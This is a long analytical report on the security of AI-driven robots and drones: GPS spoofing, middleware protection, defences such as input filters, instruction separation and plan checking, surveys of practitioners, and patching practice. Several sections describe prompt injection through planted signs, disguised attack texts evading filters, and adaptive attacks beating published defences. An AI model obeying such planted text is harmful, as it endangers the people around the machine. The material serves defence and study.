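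Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract on May 4. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of planning, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, a similar stage with drones, and a final review. If the programme started in February, the ground exercises would be under way in December 2026 and the programme would end in early 2028. No results appear to be public yet.

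### Checking a position against other evidence

A sensor cross-check compares two measurements of the same thing, such as speed from the satellite receiver and from a downward-facing camera, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. How well this works depends on the drift the attacker chooses, as the drift formula showed, and on how many false alarms the owner will accept.

If a check takes one reading per second and 1% of normal readings exceed its threshold, it would give 36 false alarms an hour, and the crew would soon switch it off. Requiring three high readings in a row would cut false alarms to about one every eleven days but delay detection by two seconds. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. Satellite signals that bounce off a building can stay wrong for many seconds, so a drone in a city would have more false alarms than predicted.

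Measured detection rates vary widely. In the simulated swarm described earlier, comparing transmitter directions exposed the attack in 13–60% of ten-second windows. If the windows were independent, the chance of missing the attack for a full minute would be 43% at the lowest rate and less than 1% at the highest. Park and Yoo's filter monitor caught every simulated attack, but they tested only some drift speeds. Neither result includes the wind, vibration and signal reflections of a real flight.

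Authenticating satellite signals lets receivers detect forged navigation data. Galileo, the EU's satellite-navigation system, has offered authenticated signals to civilian users since July 2025. Each satellite sends its navigation data with a short code that only the holder of a secret key could have calculated, then reveals the key so that the receiver can check the code. A forger can learn the key at that point too, but the receiver no longer accepts newly arriving codes made with it.

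Galileo's message authentication has a delay of about 30 seconds, during which a drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 450 metres. The receiver also needs its own approximate clock, or a forger could replay old data. A larger weakness is that Galileo authenticates the content of the message but not its arrival time, so meaconing (rebroadcasting genuine signals) still works. Authentication also does not prevent jamming.

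When a drone loses or rejects its satellite signal, it can continue on inertial sensors, but small sensor errors quickly add up to large position errors. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of ½ × b × t² after t seconds. With an error of 0.02 metres per second squared, plausible for a cheap sensor, the drone is 1 metre off after ten seconds, 36 metres off after a minute and 900 metres off after five minutes. An airliner's much more expensive inertial unit drifts by a few kilometres an hour at most. A small drone can therefore rely on inertial sensors long enough to leave a jammed area or land, but seldom long enough to finish its mission. If the drone detects spoofing late, its inertial position estimate also starts from the spoofer's false position.

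### Protecting the messages inside a robot

SROS 2, a set of security tools for ROS 2, can protect the messages between a robot's programs. The integrator gives each program a digital certificate and signs a list of the message channels it may read or write. Programs check each other's certificates before they communicate, and encryption keeps outsiders from reading the traffic. With strict rules, a hacked camera program could not send commands to the motors, and an outsider could not have inserted the false lidar readings that stopped the language-model robot described earlier.

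ROS 2 leaves this protection off by default, and writing the rules takes time. A robot with 40 programs and 100 channels has 8,000 possible permissions, counting reading and writing separately. An integrator in a hurry may allow far too many, much as Shark's certificates were too permissive and let one vacuum command others.

Mayoral-Vilches, who helped create SROS 2, and colleagues cite two studies of its weaknesses. One found flaws in its design, and the other showed that a supply-chain attack could steal the stored keys and compromise control of an autonomous vehicle. Encryption does not protect against someone with a valid key, and the Unitree G1 kept a key where any program on the robot could read it.

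These weaknesses are more serious now that language models read robot messages. Liu and colleagues point out that a forged message might once have affected a single control program, but a language model may now treat it as trusted evidence for a whole plan. They recommend attaching each message's origin to its content, so that later stages can rely on it only as far as its origin warrants.

### Training the model to resist

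Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. For each training image, the developer first searches for the most damaging small change, then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway:

minimise over θ the average of [the largest L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

If the search takes ten steps, each round of training needs roughly eleven times the usual computing. The finished model runs as fast as before, which suits a small drone. But the developer has to choose ε and the type of change in advance, and a large sticker may be outside both. Liu and colleagues note that this training also requires access to the model's weights, so a robot maker that rents a closed model over the internet cannot do it.

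### Filters, and attackers who rewrite their text

An input filter examines text before it reaches the model. The researcher who tested hostile labels on a simulated wheeled robot also built a filter that combined fixed rules with a check on meaning. In a small test, it blocked every known attack text and accepted all 20 harmless commands. The researcher then disguised the attacks in 19 ways and tried each disguise 30 times. The disguised attacks got through in 58 of the 570 runs, or about 10%.

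That average may understate the danger, because an attacker needs only one disguise that works, and two that nearly always worked could account for almost all of the 58 successes. Twenty harmless commands are also too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 14%, which would make a delivery robot useless.

Defences have done worse in tests on chatbots and software agents. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks beat most of the defences over 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A filter's score against a fixed list of attacks is therefore poor evidence of how it will do against someone who can keep trying.

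### Separating instructions from observations

Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether the source of a piece of text has the authority to change what the robot does, whereas a filter tests whether the text is malicious. A shop sign that reads "turn left" may not be malicious, but it should not be able to redirect a delivery robot unless the robot's owner has given signs that authority.

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) built such a system for software agents in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program for the task. A second model processes the untrusted material but can only return data, and ordinary code tracks where each item came from. The system completed 77% of test tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a modest reduction in exchange for a guarantee that does not depend on recognising hostile text.

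Separation would help a robot less than it would help an email assistant. It probably would not have stopped the simulated drone from landing among debris, because the sign there contained false information and no orders.

Another approach checks the finished plan. RoboGuard, one of the systems in Liu and colleagues' survey, turns general safety rules into precise logical conditions for the robot's surroundings. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran et al., 2025) reports that RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans under jailbreak attacks from 92% to below 2.5% and also withstood attacks adapted to it. The model that writes the conditions never sees the user's prompt, so a jailbreak cannot reach it directly. However, RoboGuard could still approve an unsafe plan if the map of the surroundings is false, because it checks the plan against that map.

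### A simple controller that can take over

The remaining option is to accept that the learned component will make mistakes and limit their effects. A small conventional controller monitors the machine's speed and surroundings, and takes over before the machine exceeds a fixed limit. Because this controller has a narrow task, engineers can test it thoroughly or even prove it correct.

A collision controller has to act early enough for the cart to stop. The cart needs a distance of v × t + v²/(2a), where v is its speed, t the controller's delay and a the braking. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, this is 1.2 metres. If a large language model makes the decision and takes two seconds, the distance rises to 5 metres, and the cart would keep stopping in any busy corridor. This is a good reason to use a simple controller for collisions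 and slower models for checking whether a task is sensible.

The controller depends on its own sensors, so false readings can mislead it too. An attacker may also want the robot to stop. Liu and colleagues cite an attack that repeatedly triggers a robot's safety responses until the robot does no useful work. They argue that trials should report false stops, delays and completed tasks as well as blocked attacks, because a robot that never moves would get a perfect score on blocked attacks alone.

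Feng and colleagues call for hardware safeguards as well as software ones. The override also has to be out of an intruder's reach, unlike the safety controllers with default passwords in older Mobile Industrial Robots machines. The isolation tested in HACMS is one way to achieve this, and it doesn't depend on understanding the learned component.

### Sixteen teams at DEF CON

In August 2026, the security firm VicOne ran a contest at DEF CON 34 on attacking AI-driven robots. The challenges covered AI models, perception, cloud services, robot communications and embedded computers. According to the firm's results, reported in The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026), 16 teams achieved 25 solves. Teams solved nearly every core challenge at least once, but one embedded challenge that involved cryptography and firmware went unsolved.

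A solve proves that outsiders could get through a particular challenge in the time available. Teams averaged about 1.6 solves each, but this is not a success rate, because the published results omit how many challenges there were, how many attempts failed and how long each took. The unsolved challenge may have been well protected, or the teams may just have needed more time. The organisers also chose the weaknesses, so the results cannot show how common they are in robots on sale.

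To test a defence, a contest would need to give some teams the protected robot and others the same robot without protection. Even then, 16 teams are a small sample. If six of eight teams broke the unprotected robot and two of eight broke the protected one, there would still be about a 7% chance of a gap at least that large in the defence's favour even if the defence had no effect. HACMS got more evidence from a single red team by having it attack the same aircraft before and after the rebuild.

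VicOne has turned its findings into a free add-on for Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, so that developers can try the attacks on a virtual copy of their own robot. They can repeat a scenario after every software update to catch old flaws that have returned. However, a stored scenario does not adapt, so a defence that passes it may still fail against a human attacker who changes tactics.

### Which defence stops what

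The last column shows who is in a practical position to keep each defence working, whatever the law requires.

| Defence | Attack it stops | Attack it leaves open | Who must maintain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified kernel and isolated programs | Spread from one hacked program to the controls | Jamming, false sensor data, harmful commands from an authorised account | Developer |
| Command monitor | Valid commands at a dangerous time or in a dangerous combination | Misuse that no rule covers | Developer for general rules, integrator for the particular machine |
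| Sensor cross-check | Sudden jumps and fast drifts | Slow drifts, attacks on both sensors | Developer |
| Authenticated satellite signals | Forged navigation data | Rebroadcast signals, jamming | Developer, with updates installed by the deployer |
| Inertial fallback | Short periods of jamming | Long jamming, a false position accepted earlier | Developer, with calibration by the deployer |
| Middleware authentication, encryption and access rules | Messages from unknown programs, eavesdropping | Stolen keys, rules that allow too much | Integrator for the rules, deployer for the keys |
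| Adversarial training | Small input changes like those used in training | Larger or unfamiliar changes | Developer |
| Input filter | Known attack texts | Reworded attacks, false statements | Developer |
| Separation of instructions from observations | Orders from unauthorised sources | False information that the task depends on | Developer for the mechanism, integrator for the list of trusted sources |
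| Plan check | Plans that break a stated safety rule | A false map, dangers that no rule mentions | Developer for the checker, integrator for the site's rules |
| Simple controller with override | Movements beyond fixed limits, whatever the cause | False readings, forced stops, harm within the limits | Developer for the controller, integrator for the limits, deployer for regular tests |

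## Surveys of robot and machine-learning developers

Developers have to maintain most of the defences in the table above, and integrators have to maintain most of the rest. Most of the evidence on whether they know how to do this comes from surveys and interviews, in which people describe their own knowledge and practice. Few of these studies are large, and the ones about robots are among the smallest.

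### Four surveys of roboticists

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) brings together four surveys. Alias Robotics ran the ROS survey with the research institute Joanneum Research and posted the PX4 survey on its own.

| Community | Year and recruitment | Responses | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROS | 2019, posts on the ROS forum | 52 | 36% used protection specific to robots, and 26% did security assessments |
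| PX4 | 2020, a post on the PX4 forum | 11 | 27% had seen a security issue |
| ROS-Industrial (ROS for factory robots) | December 2020, an online European conference | 23 to 55, depending on the question | 93% thought their robot could be hacked |
| European Robotics Forum | 2020, security sessions in Málaga | Unknown | 86% held integrators and robot vendors responsible for cyber incidents |

Of the ROS respondents, 30% worked at universities, 18% for software vendors and 14% for robot manufacturers. Half had used ROS for at least five years. They mainly protected the network around the robot, with 53% using firewalls or intrusion detection and 48% dividing their networks into segments. These measures offer little protection once an attacker is on the same network segment as the robot. Although 73% of respondents thought they had invested too little in security, and the same share said their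 organisation was willing to invest, only 26% had done so that year.

These percentages may come from fewer than 52 people. Alias Robotics published its first results in 2019, when it had 43 responses, and the figures for robot-specific protection, assessments, investment and observed attacks were identical to the later ones. The later account probably reused them, since the share of university respondents fell from 34% to 30% as more people answered, and it would be surprising if none of the security figures had changed too.

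With only 52 respondents, the true share of ROS users with robot-specific protection could be anywhere from about 23% to 49%, even if the sample were random. The respondents were volunteers, and the questionnaire took 15 to 20 minutes, so people who already cared about security were more likely to finish it. That would make security practice look better than it was. But in a reply to the *Call for participation (II) to survey the security in robotics*, one forum member objected that the survey asked for email addresses, employers and precise locations. This may have kept away people who are careful with their data, which would make practice look worse than it was.

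Alias Robotics' commercial interest is another possible source of bias, but other evidence is consistent with the survey's result. Ubuntu's *Open Source Robotics Challenges* cites research on industrial robots in which 76% of the experts surveyed had never carried out a professional security assessment, close to the 74% implied by the ROS survey.

Engineers who understand the danger may still leave security measures off to save time, so low use does not necessarily mean ignorance. ROS respondents rated the difficulty of setting up security at 6.6 out of 10 for the original ROS and 5 for ROS 2. In *SROS2*, Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022) argue that robot security will suffer badly unless the tools are easy to use.

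### Who had seen an attack

About 9% of ROS respondents had seen a cyberattack on a robot, compared with 27% of PX4 respondents. These figures are easy to misread as evidence that drones are attacked three times as often. *Robot cybersecurity, a review*, the author's announcement on the PX4 forum, presents both figures as sightings of cyberattacks.

The two surveys asked different questions. Alias Robotics' first report describes the 9% as people who had "witnessed or suspected" an attack, so some may only have suspected one. The PX4 survey asked whether people had seen any security issues in PX4. A developer who had read about a missing password check could truthfully say yes without having seen an attack.

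The PX4 figure also represents only three of 11 respondents. If the 11 had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 61%. The three-minute poll was partly meant to help Alias Robotics extend its protection product to drones, according to *Cyber security in PX4, survey and input* (2020). Mayoral-Vilches considers the sample too small for major conclusions.

The 86% figure from the European Robotics Forum measures opinion about who ought to be responsible, among people who had chosen to attend security sessions. Only 14% would have held the end user responsible. At least some specialists therefore rejected the practice of leaving security to the customer, but the figure does not show what their own companies did.

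### Machine-learning teams in 2020

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations about attacks on their models. In some smaller organisations, one person held both roles.

Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. (The paper's introduction says 25 of 28, apparently counting the three government bodies that gave no usable answer among those lacking tools.) Five of the 28 reported a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was more worried about phishing and ordinary malware, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

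Popular machine-learning libraries did not generally protect against such attacks, but many security analysts assumed they did because large companies had published them. One organisation that rented its models as a cloud service expected the provider to make them robust. This reliance on suppliers was natural, since 26 of the 28 organisations built on somebody else's library or service.

The interviews provide less evidence about robots. Ten organisations said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, two chose adversarial examples, and none chose adversarial objects in the physical world. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that none chose physical objects because none of them made products such as cars or drones. They also acknowledge that the sample left out start-ups, came mostly from the United States and Europe, and contained many organisations in security-sensitive fields.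 Ten of the organisations interviewed were cybersecurity firms, which makes the lack of knowledge more striking.

Fifteen interviews with practitioners in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) help explain these answers. The practitioners tended to confuse attacks on models with ordinary security threats. Thirteen mentioned defences, and all thirteen named conventional ones such as passwords or encryption. One described machine-learning security as a "concern of the other teams".

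### The 2022 survey

The best numbers come from *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), in which Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners with an anonymous 32-question questionnaire. They recruited first from their own contacts, then by sending direct messages to members of online machine-learning communities. They paid no one, to avoid attracting people who only wanted the money.

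Twenty-four respondents (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. Grosse and colleagues read the descriptions and found that only five clearly concerned attacks on machine learning. Six were data breaches, four were other conventional attacks such as crypto-mining on stolen computing power, and nine were too vague to classify.

Two of the five reports involved autonomous vehicles whose image-recognition errors led to dangerous path planning. The people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. If they were right, these were safety failures, and only three of the five reports involved attacks. In one of those three, workers hired to label training data stalled or sabotaged the labelling because they feared that automation would replace them.

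About half of the respondents thought an attack on their AI in the next 12 months was unlikely. Those who knew more about machine-learning security were more concerned about particular attacks. This could mean that knowing less about the subject makes people worry less, or that worried people learn more about it. A single survey cannot show which.

The sample probably overstates how much practitioners knew. One of the communities was built around a toolbox for testing models against attacks, and nine people who looked at the questionnaire declined to take part because they felt they knew too little or thought the topic did not concern them.

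Low concern may also have been reasonable. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a follow-up led by Grosse, suggests that outsiders often have too little access to companies' models for the attack surface to be large. Many respondents in the 2022 survey dismissed adversarial examples for this reason, and said an attacker could not reach the data their model would see. The argument is much weaker for a delivery robot, because anybody on the pavement can hold something up in front of its camera.

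### More recent evidence

The 2020 and 2022 studies predate the common use of language models in products. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) offer newer but much weaker evidence in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They surveyed 12 professionals, recruited through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for their university's alumni. Some of the answers may therefore be a few years older than the paper.

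Five of the 12 had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Kakkad and colleagues also found that people's concern about attacks on models was linked to a background in security but not to one in machine learning. They concluded that machine-learning engineers need security education.

The statistics are too weak to support that conclusion. A p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the one observed if no link existed, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The two tests of security background gave 0.017 and 0.035, and the two tests of machine-learning background gave 0.056 and 0.101. The difference between 0.035 and 0.056 is trivial in a sample of 12. Ten of the 12 people had worked in machine learning, which left only two for comparison. The team also ran six such tests, and adjusting for that would lower the cut-off to about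 0.008. Both security results would then fail, and only a link with a background in privacy would remain significant.

In the second part of the study, 15 security enthusiasts studying at Carnegie Mellon University tried two puzzles about manipulating a model through its training data. Nine had previously learned about attacks on websites from security puzzles, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning this way. After trying the two puzzles, more of the students saw a connection between machine learning and security. The study measured opinions and had no comparison group, so it shows that the puzzles interested people who already liked security puzzles, but not whether the puzzles can train an engineer to protect a model.

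Larger surveys cover other topics. The Linux Foundation's *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness Report* (2026) surveyed 843 people in the software industry about the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with software. According to CyberMaterial, 66% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with the act, and 41% of organisations had not worked out whether it applied to them. *The CRA Readiness Reality* (Liu, 2026) puts the share with little or no familiarity at 62% the year before. A four-point rise between two samples of this size could easily be chance, so awareness has probably stayed about the same. People can also know how to secure a robot without knowing this law.

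*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) states that practitioners' awareness of machine-learning security is generally quite low. This is a fair summary of earlier studies, but the paper adds no new measurement of awareness, so the evidence is older than the publication date suggests.

### Do roboticists, security staff and machine-learning staff know different things?

People often attribute these results to differences in training. Roboticists learn to prevent accidents, security staff learn to protect networks, and machine-learning staff learn to make models accurate. As a result, there can be attacks on autonomous machines that none of these groups is trained to handle.

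In the earlier example of the misleading rooftop sign, the drone lands among debris. The roboticist finds that the motors and flight controller worked properly, the security analyst finds no intruder in the logs, and the machine-learning engineer finds that the model read the sign correctly. Each could conclude that their own part was fine, and nobody would have asked whether a stranger's sign should determine where the drone lands.

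The surveys give this explanation some support. In the first results from the ROS survey, 43% of respondents knew of safety standards for robots, but only 22% knew of security standards. The security analysts in the Microsoft interviews trusted machine-learning libraries without good reason. In the 2022 survey, 82% of respondents reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% reported knowledge of security, 28.7% reported knowledge of machine-learning security, and 17.3% reported all three. About 63% of those who knew machine learning did not report any knowledge of security.

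But only 43% of ROS respondents knew of safety standards, so it is doubtful that roboticists are knowledgeable about safety. Machine-learning practitioners also often bring up conventional security. When Grosse and colleagues asked them an open question about the most pressing security challenges for AI, the answers mentioned conventional security problems 35 times and attacks on machine learning 21 times.

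In the 2022 figures, people who knew about security were no less likely than others to know about machine learning. Of the participants, 30.2% knew about both, compared with the 28.3% (82% of 34.5%) expected if the two were unrelated. This evidence is limited because Grosse and colleagues looked for participants in machine-learning communities, where network specialists who know nothing about models would rarely appear.

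No study here used the same questions for all three groups. The ROS results do not cover knowledge of machine learning, and the machine-learning studies do not cover robot safety. The data therefore show that many people lack one or more of the skills, but only suggest that the missing skills differ by profession.

A direct test would give all three groups the same robot and count the flaws each group found. Researchers would need about 95 people per group, or nearly 300 in total, to reliably distinguish a group in which 40% find a given flaw from one in which 60% do. That is several times the size of the ROS survey. Mixed teams of three would also be worth testing, because a company doesn't need every employee to have every skill if the right people work together.

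### A university course on attacking and defending robots

Mittal and Chen (2023), in *AI Security Threats against Pervasive Robotic Systems*, describe a course at Mississippi State University designed to combine these skills. Its seven modules are an introduction with examples, attack surfaces and penetration testing, sensors, attacks on model training, attacks on finished models, actuators (the parts that move the robot), and ethics.

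Students work with a small wheeled robot that costs about $170, or a free simulator. In one exercise, they design an obstacle that fools the robot's camera, then write code to recognise when the camera should not be trusted. In another, they train a model to follow voice commands and see how bad training examples affect the robot's navigation. Students must have taken a course in AI or machine learning, while courses in robotics and cybersecurity are only recommended. The exercises therefore mainly teach security and robotics to people who already know some machine learning.

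Mittal and Chen surveyed first- and fourth-year students in August of 2021 and 2022 to show that students needed such a course. They first told the students about an experiment in which stickers made a vision system misread road signs. Of the new first-year students, 86% were surprised that this was possible. Of the fourth-year computer science students who responded, 90% did not believe they had the skills to check their own models for exploitable weaknesses, and 96% knew no way to protect a robot's AI.

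These are the most direct figures on robots and AI together, but the description of the surveys omits the number of students, and hearing about a surprising attack just before the questions may have lowered their confidence. Students may also overestimate or underestimate their own skills, since someone who has never tried to attack a model cannot easily judge how hard it is. The surveys took place before the course, so they measure the need for training but not the course's effect. Having students secure an unfamiliar robot before and after the course would measure that effect.

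### AI security as a job

Employers and colleges also need a shared description of what a job involves, and many in the United States use the NICE Framework, NIST's catalogue of cybersecurity work. In *Supporting AI/ML Security Workers through an Adversarial Techniques, Tools, and Common Knowledge*, Fazelnia, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2022) pointed out that the framework had no role for people who secure AI, although job advertisements for them were increasing. They proposed one and reviewed 860 papers to compile a reference catalogue for it, which lists 102 attacks and 65 ways to reduce them.

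NICE has since added AI security as a "competency area" rather than a work role. A work role lists tasks that somebody has to do and the knowledge and skills they require, while a competency area lists only knowledge and skills. It can help a college plan a course or an employer assess an applicant, but it does not make anyone responsible for testing a robot's object detector.

The AI Security area first appeared in March 2024 with only a title and a short description. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0*, released on December 3, 2025, added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements and changed the description. The earlier description, which CISA still quotes, covered securing AI against cyberattacks, keeping it contained and countering malicious AI. The new one covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, which applies as much to an office worker using a chatbot as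 to an engineer defending a drone.

The latest update, NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (April 28, 2026), added a work role for managing supply-chain risk, which could cover poisoned models bought from outside, but no role for AI security. NIST plans to add AI-related tasks to existing roles and possibly to new ones.

The closest match for robots is a role in operational technology security engineering, which NICE added in March 2025. A factory hiring someone to secure a robot with learned components could combine that role with the AI Security competency area and add its own requirements for robot safety. It would also have to write its own tasks for protecting the robot's models.

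## Who looks after security in organisations that use robots and drones

Most robots and drones are used by organisations that did not build them. Surveys of developers are few and small, and surveys that ask hospitals, factories, airlines or police forces who secures their machines are even harder to find. The closest evidence covers operational technology in general, which includes factory robot arms but also pumps, boilers and power equipment.

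### What integrators see at their customers' plants

For *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, Katulić, Sumina and colleagues (2026) held three focus groups with 11 people from four Croatian integrators, whose customers produce energy, chemicals, medicines, and food and drink. The integrators said that plant owners had limited awareness of security, and that it differed between small and large companies and between domestic and foreign ones. After an incident, restarting production usually took priority over a detailed search for the cause. Firewalls and encrypted remote connections were more common than protection designed for industrial equipment.

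Integrators often maintain robots after handing them over. The most important finding for robots is that if the maintenance contract does not specify who watches for attacks and who responds to them, the owner and the integrator can each assume that the other is doing it.

Eleven people are too few to show how common any of this is. Integrators also have some reason to describe their customers as unprepared, because they sell the remedy. Every group included at least one company director, and in two groups everyone worked for the same firm, so the engineers may have been careful about what they admitted.

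Katulić and colleagues review earlier studies with similar findings. In a survey of 375 employees in energy infrastructure, a lack of skills was among the main threats to security. Interviews elsewhere found that companies add security tasks to existing jobs without enough training. Owners at ten infrastructure companies had trouble keeping an inventory of their equipment, which matters for robots because a security team cannot patch those it does not know about.

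Owners also leave known flaws unpatched. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) found that owners often fail to keep devices up to date, and suggests they do this to avoid stopping production. That study looked at equipment exposed to the public internet, whose owners may be less careful than average. Delay can be a sensible choice. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) explains that, under official guidance, plants should weigh a patch against lost production, physical safety and the configurations the vendor has certified. Owners who cannot patch yet can isolate the device or monitor it more closely.

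### Four ways to assign the work

An organisation can assign robot and drone security to its IT security staff, the engineers who run the machines, a specialised team, or an outside firm. No study in this report compares the four directly, so the table is based mainly on what each group has access to.

| Arrangement | What it can see | What it may change | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
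| Central IT security team | Network traffic, user accounts, published warnings | Firewalls, passwords, which devices may connect | Activity inside the machine, and how a fix affects its movement |
| Plant or flight-safety engineers | Odd movements, stoppages, near misses | Programs, speed limits, whether the machine runs at all | An intruder who leaves the movement normal |
| Dedicated product or AI security team | Model versions, prompts, test results | Filters, tests, approval of new models | Conventional flaws elsewhere, and conditions at each site |
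| Maker or contractor | Source code, and sometimes the whole fleet | Firmware and cloud services | The customer's network and any changes made on site |

A central IT team usually has the most security training but often cannot manage a drone's onboard computers. Some organisations still require IT to manage every device. If a police force with this rule buys rooftop drones that IT cannot manage, everyone may ignore the new attack surface. Sheh and colleagues recommend changing the rule so that the force deliberately admits the drones to its network and protects them by other means.

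IT staff have reason to care about drone security even if no attacker wants the drone itself. A police drone may connect to the dispatch system, maps and an outside company's cloud service, and an attacker could use the drone as the least protected way into all of them. Each connection also adds another organisation with some responsibility for security.

Engineers know how the machine normally behaves and can stop it, but they tend to look for faults rather than intruders. If crews report losing satellite navigation, a flight-safety department can see that many of them lost it over the same area, but it is less likely to notice a stolen password for the ground station. New technology can also seem more familiar than it is. Sheh and colleagues give the example of a new drone that automatically corrects for wind. It feels the same to fly as the old one, so the organisation may keep its old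 safety procedures, even though the new drone depends on sensors that can fail or receive false signals.

A dedicated team could test whether a new model version follows instructions written on a wall sign, which neither IT staff nor maintenance engineers are likely to try. It is unclear how many organisations that use robots have such a team. A team at a hospital or warehouse would also depend on the maker for access, since it cannot retrain a closed model or inspect its training data.

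The maker has that access and can provide repairs to every customer, but customers have little control over how quickly it acts. Mayoral-Vilches found that the robot maker ABB repaired some flaws quickly and left others open for years. A contractor can be more readily available, but it is responsible only for the work its contract covers.

Many organisations will have a mix of these arrangements, which creates gaps between them. *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026), an opinion piece from the industrial trade fair Hannover Messe, describes how production staff see a robot as equipment, IT staff see network traffic, maintenance staff think about availability, and safety staff look for hazards. A flaw from the same spring shows how such a split could affect a repair.

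### One patch for a factory arm

The flaw described earlier in Universal Robots' factory arms, rated 9.8 out of 10, lets attackers in through a service called the Dashboard Server. In *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), Universal Robots tells customers to install version 5.25.1 of PolyScope, the arm's software.

Universal Robots ships its arms with their network ports closed, so an arm is exposed only if someone has opened the port for this service. An integrator might have done so years ago to let a central computer control the arm, and may be the only person who remembers that it is open.

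The company's firewall normally keeps out strangers on the internet, but there may be little to stop an intruder who is already on the plant's network. Vera Mens of the security firm Claroty, who discovered the flaw, says in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that these networks are often flat, meaning they have no internal barriers between devices. An attacker who gets into one computer on a flat network could then take over a whole fleet of robot arms.

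Version 5.25.1, which fixes the security flaw, was available before Universal Robots published its advisory on May 11. The company's *Safety Notice* (2026), dated March 24, had already given that version as the remedy for a different problem in versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0. Some services kept running although the screen showed them as disabled. Some also accepted remote commands while a person was standing beside the arm and controlling it by hand, so the arm could move unexpectedly and injure that person. A plant that followed the notice promptly was therefore protected from the security flaw almost seven weeks before the advisory. The flaw also affects versions older than 5.17, but plants using those versions had no reason to act in March.

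The two warnings may also have reached different people. The company addressed the safety notice to its customers and asked them to confirm receipt, so it probably went to whoever handles machine safety. The security warning appeared on the company's website and in a CISA bulletin on May 14, alongside 17 other advisories, 16 of them about Siemens products. An IT analyst who did not know that the plant had these arms could easily have skipped it.

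Early readers could also have misjudged which arms were safe. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), published on May 8, lists 5.21.1 as the fixed version. The GCVE (2026) record, updated on May 11, gives the correct version, 5.25.1. Someone who checked an arm running version 5.22 on May 8 would have wrongly concluded that it needed no patch.

At least six jobs follow from the warning. Universal Robots does not assign them to particular staff, so this is one plausible division:

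| Job | Who could do it | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the flaw | IT security or safety staff | That the plant has these arms |
| Find the exposed arms | Engineers for the versions, IT for the network | Which ports someone opened, and why |
| Decide when to patch | Plant manager, with IT and safety staff | The cost of stopping and the risk of waiting |
| Stop the line | Production supervisor | Which other machines depend on the arm |
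| Install the patch | Maintenance staff or the integrator | Whether add-ons work with the new version |
| Check the result | Robot programmer and safety engineer for movement, IT for the network | How the arm moved before the update |

Someone has to visit each arm to install the patch. Universal Robots' *PolyScope 5 Software Update* describes inserting a USB stick into the control box, selecting the update and waiting for the box to restart. The company warns customers to check their programs afterwards, because an update may change the path the arm follows. An arm that already passed close to a worker or another machine might now pass closer, so an IT technician working alone should not put it back into service.

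Robotiq, which sells add-ons for these arms, says installing the update takes 15 to 20 minutes. One person updating 40 arms one at a time would need 10 to 13 hours. If testing the programs took another hour per arm, the total would be at least 50 hours, and the line would be stopped for some of that time.

Robotiq also tells customers to update PolyScope only when truly necessary, and to contact its support team first if they use its palletising equipment. This is reasonable advice for a working production line, and fixing a critical flaw should count as necessary. But a maintenance worker who follows Robotiq's instructions and hasn't seen the security warning would have good reason not to update the arm.

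A plant that cannot patch immediately can temporarily follow Universal Robots' advice to put the arms behind a firewall, allow connections only from trusted computers, and disable the Dashboard Server if nothing uses it. Disabling the server may fail on the versions covered by the March notice, where the screen could show a service as disabled while it was still running. The notice does not list the affected services, so an owner cannot tell from it whether the Dashboard Server was one of them. Closing the port is a better choice because the arm's own firewall worked correctly.

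The IT team could make that change, but it would need the engineers to confirm that no other equipment uses the connection. Neither group could safely complete the repair alone. Universal Robots treats installation as the customer's job. In its March notice, the company even claims that customers who fail to update release it from all liability, although whether that claim holds is a legal question.

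### Hospital robots patched by their maker

Aethon's TUG robots carry medicines and supplies around hospitals, taking lifts and opening doors by themselves. IT Brew's *JekyllBot5 could have allowed hackers to take over hospital robots* (2022) reports that, according to Aethon, more than 150 hospitals used them. Daniel Brodie of the hospital-security firm Cynerio said in CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs* that most of the hospitals had two to three dozen, which implies roughly 3,600 to 5,400 robots.

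Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022) describes how an employee installing the firm's product at a hospital in late 2021 happened to notice unusual network traffic that seemed to come from lift and door sensors. The traffic led to the server that directs the hospital's robots, where an open web page showed their positions, maps of the hospital and images from their cameras.

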